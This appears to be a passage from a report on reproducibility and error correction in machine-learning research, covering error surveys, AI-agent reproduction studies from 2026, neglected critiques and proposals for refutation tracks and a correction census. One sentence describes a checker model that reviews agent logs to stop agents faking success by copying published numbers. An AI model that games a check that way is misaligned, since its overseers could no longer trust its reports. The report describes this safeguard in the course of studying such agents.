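Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 162, or 64% (cited in *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The other 36% were not necessarily wrong, because a paper can omit a detail needed to reproduce it, and the person reproducing it can make mistakes.

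In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They tested whether the reported numbers were possible, since proportions that should add up to one, for instance, sometimes don't. They also checked how the papers handled multiple significance tests. They found demonstrable errors in 22 papers, although a paper's main conclusion can still be correct despite an error of this kind.

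A much larger survey, *To Err Is Human* (2025), used a language model to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The model flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of them, and potentially substantive mistakes in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. These percentages don't measure how often papers make wrong claims, because they count suspected mistakes, most often in mathematics and formulas. A paper with a wrong formula in one section may still have a correct main claim.

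Human checks suggest that automated findings can be fairly reliable when the task is narrow. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Their system found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Most of the reported discrepancies were therefore real, but these figures don't measure how many the system missed or how many affect a paper's conclusion.

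*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), a study of biology papers, came closer to counting wrong claims because it examined individual claims instead of whole papers. Its AI system extracted 3,180 claims from 93 papers and judged that other published work contradicted 6.85% of them. Experts agreed with 70% of the 100 contradictions they checked, which would reduce the figure to about 4.8%. But a contradiction doesn't show which paper is wrong, and the method can't find an error until someone has published evidence against it.

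These surveys would probably have missed most of the faults in the seven cases, because the original measurements were mostly correct. Someone who reran the first Othello study would have found again that linear probes fail to distinguish black pieces from white ones, and would have recorded a successful reproduction. But a paper with a missing file may be impossible to reproduce even if all its claims are correct. So the share of papers that fail a reproduction test can be higher or lower than the share that make wrong claims.

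### What AI agents can reproduce

In 2026, several groups used AI *agents*, language models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps, to reproduce papers in bulk. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents the same 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, the researchers chose the least demanding experiment that supported the central claim and decided in advance how close the agent's result had to be to the published one. A separate model checked the agent's logs so that an agent couldn't succeed by copying a number from the paper.

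The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% when agents had to train the model themselves, and 15% when they also had to write the code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 papers overall and MiniMax-M2.7 only 10. Both were given the same papers, so the difference must come from the agents or from chance.

Ignoring false successes, the reproduction rate $r$ is the product of two unknowns:

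$$r=v\,s$$

Here $v$ is the share of papers whose result is sound, and $s$ is the share of sound results that the agent reproduces. A rate of 27% could mean that 90% of the results are sound and the agent reproduces 30% of those, or that 45% are sound and it reproduces 60%. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know how often the agent reproduces results they have already confirmed, but Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with.

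Judging by the logs, the agents seem to have caused many of the failures. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most informative failures are the 76 runs that followed the paper's method but missed its result, but these could also be due to agent errors, different hardware or random variation. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the rates don't show what the leading models can do.

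Hugging Face's public challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), covered far more papers. Between 15 July and 2 August, it invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An automated judge checked the published logs. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

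The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the challenge examined about 16 claims per paper and the contested one need not be the main one. Independent attempts also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least some of them must have been flawed or have tested different things. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one case in which a reproduction had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew the finding that the paper was wrong. The challenge shows that public criticism can now reach thousands of papers in 19 days, though the criticism still needs checking.

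SAI, a company that reviews research with AI agents, audited all 168 papers selected for talks at the same conference. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. Another Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same counts of 34 and 8, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. It calls the other 58 impossible to reproduce, although they include papers with up to 40% of their claims reproduced.

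Some of SAI's findings were serious. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but 6.31% of the released model's weights had been trained. Other failures had nothing to do with whether the claim was true. For example, four papers depended on models that are no longer available.

Dong and colleagues measured how often a failed check points to something the authors should fix. They audited 36 accepted papers at a 2026 conference, STAI-X, after asking the authors what their code could and couldn't reproduce. Of 85 failed checks, 68 (80%) needed no action from the authors. A check could fail because an experiment took too long to run, for instance, or because the data was private. Three of the 48 successful checks needed action.

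The audit also shows that corrections can come before publication. Human reviewers approved 20 issues in ten papers, and the conference wouldn't publish a paper until its issues were resolved. Authors responded with new code, missing materials or clarifications, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, though they couldn't always confirm a full reproduction. A count of published follow-ups would miss these corrections.

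### Two tests on interpretability research

Two of the 2026 studies focused on interpretability. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns a project's code, compares the results with the project's report, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. Over 90% of 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the results support the conclusions.

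These rates can't be applied to published interpretability papers, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects. The scoring was also strict, since Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passing only if it passed every time. If the runs were independent, an item with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass all three only 73% of the time. One project failed because its correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 in the replication. The new result was better, but it showed that the project had evaluated only some of its examples.

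The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified and raised 51 others. Its judgements matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it couldn't run code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one human evaluator. Another author, Chenhao Tan, co-founded SAI, so this study and the ICML audit aren't fully independent.

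*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three agent systems could reproduce 16 interpretability papers when given only each paper's main claim. Human experts gave the best system between 83.3% and 92.2% on four aspects of its work, including its use of data and the design of its experiments. These scores rate how carefully the agent worked, not how many of the claims held up. An agent that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly.

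### Whether readers notice a correction

A correct follow-up has little effect if people who use the original paper never hear of it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a critique of a well-known 2019 paper on inputs designed to fool a network. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original, so at most about one in fifty papers that cite the original also cite the critique.

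The other 98% were not necessarily misled. Many may cite the original for a method or result that the critique didn't dispute, and some may criticise it without citing this reply. Schaeffer and colleagues also chose this example to illustrate neglect, so it can't show what usually happens.

Their example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, shows how hard some criticisms are to find. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that others couldn't reproduce results contributed by his co-author, but readers have to piece this together from scattered online comments.

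Retracted papers often continue to be cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 212 of 397 retracted papers (53%) still received citations at least a year after retraction, though some of those citations may discuss the retraction. The sample came from a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, where about 79% of the retracted papers weren't flagged. A critical blog post is presumably easier to miss than a formal retraction.

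Researchers could measure whether a correction reached its audience by calculating what share of papers that rely on the disputed claim, and were written at least six months after the follow-up, mention the criticism. Raw citation counts would be especially misleading for some of the seven cases. Kosinski and the Apple researchers revised their preprints under the same repository entries, so a citation may refer to the version with or without the fault. Nanda's correction exists as both a blog post and a paper, so its citations are split between the two.

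### The proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track that would review critiques under its own rules and link each one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something important, and would reject complaints about minor details.

These errors took months to years to come to light. Two prize-winning conference papers, one on privacy in 2022 and one on a training method in 2023, were each critiqued the same year they appeared. The critique of the 2023 paper claimed that the paper's main contribution was already eight years old. In reinforcement learning, a 2021 study re-examined more than 16 prominent publications from the previous six years and concluded that many of the supposed improvements weren't real.

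A mathematical error in a 2020 OpenAI paper lasted more than three years. The paper studied *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a scoring program picks the best. To measure how far this changes the model's distribution of answers, it gave the formula

$$D=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing, so the true value is 0, but the formula gives about 1.84. Other researchers had already used the formula by then, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct value changes their results.

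They also wrote a sample submission for the track, criticising a paper on *min-p sampling*, a rule for generating text that excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. ICLR had selected the paper for a talk in 2025. The critique uses the paper's own evidence and further experiments with its code, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support the central claim. The proposal recommends inviting a criticised paper's authors to take part in the review, but it summarises only the critics' side of this dispute.

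One objection is that conferences already accept important critiques. The reinforcement-learning study, for example, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized or have ties to its authors. Comparing acceptance rates for critiques and other papers of similar quality would provide better evidence than their anecdotes.

The track might also attract hostile or petty submissions. The proposed review criteria and a right of reply might limit this, but nobody can know how well they would work without a trial, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. They also accept that a refutation may be wrong, as when a refutation of a defence against adversarial inputs had to be revised. Several rounds of review could catch such errors but would delay publication of the refutation.

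### What the NeurIPS track changes

The new NeurIPS track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and has had eight editions. NeurIPS says that reproducibility studies rarely earn much credit because the field rewards novelty, and it hopes an official track will change this. After TMLR accepts a paper, a committee checks whether it suits the track.

For 2026, the journal's decision was due by 30 September, and the conference runs from 6 to 13 December. A study that TMLR accepted in late June 2025 could therefore wait more than 17 months to be presented. The first public version doesn't have to wait, because authors can post a preprint while the journal reviews the study. The track may speed up corrections indirectly if the chance to present at a conference persuades more people to do the work.

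However, the NeurIPS track would exclude many of the follow-ups in this reference. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits it to studies of work published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. That would rule out the taxi follow-up, which criticises a paper from 2024, and Ullman's reply, which answered a psychology preprint within two weeks. Reproducibility must also be the central focus, so a study that reproduces a result and tests how far it generalises would qualify, but a short proof that a method can't identify truth might not. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a separate track partly for critiques of this kind, where the original results are reproducible but the interpretation is wrong.

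### A feasible census

A census should select claims whether or not anyone has criticised them. Researchers could list all preprints about language models first posted in 2024, identify striking claims by the attention they received in their first month, and draw 50 of them at random. Later citations would be a poor criterion, because a public dispute can attract citations. Starting from conference papers would be easier, but would leave out claims that drew a reply as preprints and never reached a conference.

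Two people would then copy the main claim from the first version of each paper without looking at anything published later, because someone who already knows the criticism may choose the sentence it refutes. A second team would search citing papers, revised versions, blogs and public code repositories for follow-ups published within two years of each paper. Repositories are a promising source because readers post dated reports of problems there. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has already used such reports to study reproduction problems in 1,149 papers.

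A third team would judge each pair of claim and follow-up with names, dates and venues removed. They would record whether the follow-up upheld, narrowed, reinterpreted or reversed the claim, and separately whether the follow-up was sound. At least two people should judge every pair independently, so that the census can include how often they disagree. Experts will still recognize famous disputes, but removing the names should reduce the influence of reputation in less familiar cases.

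To measure speed, the census should report the share of all claims corrected within 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The average lag among corrected claims would understate the typical delay, because it leaves out corrections that haven't happened yet. In a two-year census, the taxi claim would have counted as uncorrected, because its follow-up took 27 months.

With 10 corrected claims out of 50, the estimated rate would be 20%. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

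$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly:

| Claims in the sample | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

A sample of fifty claims is large enough to distinguish a correction rate of 20% from one of 50%, but too small to distinguish 20% from 25%.

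The share of wrong claims that get corrected is harder to estimate, because researchers would have to test some of the 40 uncorrected claims themselves. If they tested 12 at random and found 3 wrong, they would estimate that 10 of the 40 were wrong. Adding the 10 corrected claims gives 20 wrong claims, half of them corrected. But the 95% interval for 3 out of 12 is about 9% to 53%, so even if the count of corrected claims were exact, the share of wrong claims corrected could be anywhere from 32% to 74%.

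These tests would also be the expensive part. 机器之心 reports a median cost of about $8,900 for one of SAI's full reproductions, or roughly $107,000 for 12. Besides rerunning the original experiments, an expert would have to test a plausible alternative explanation for each claim.
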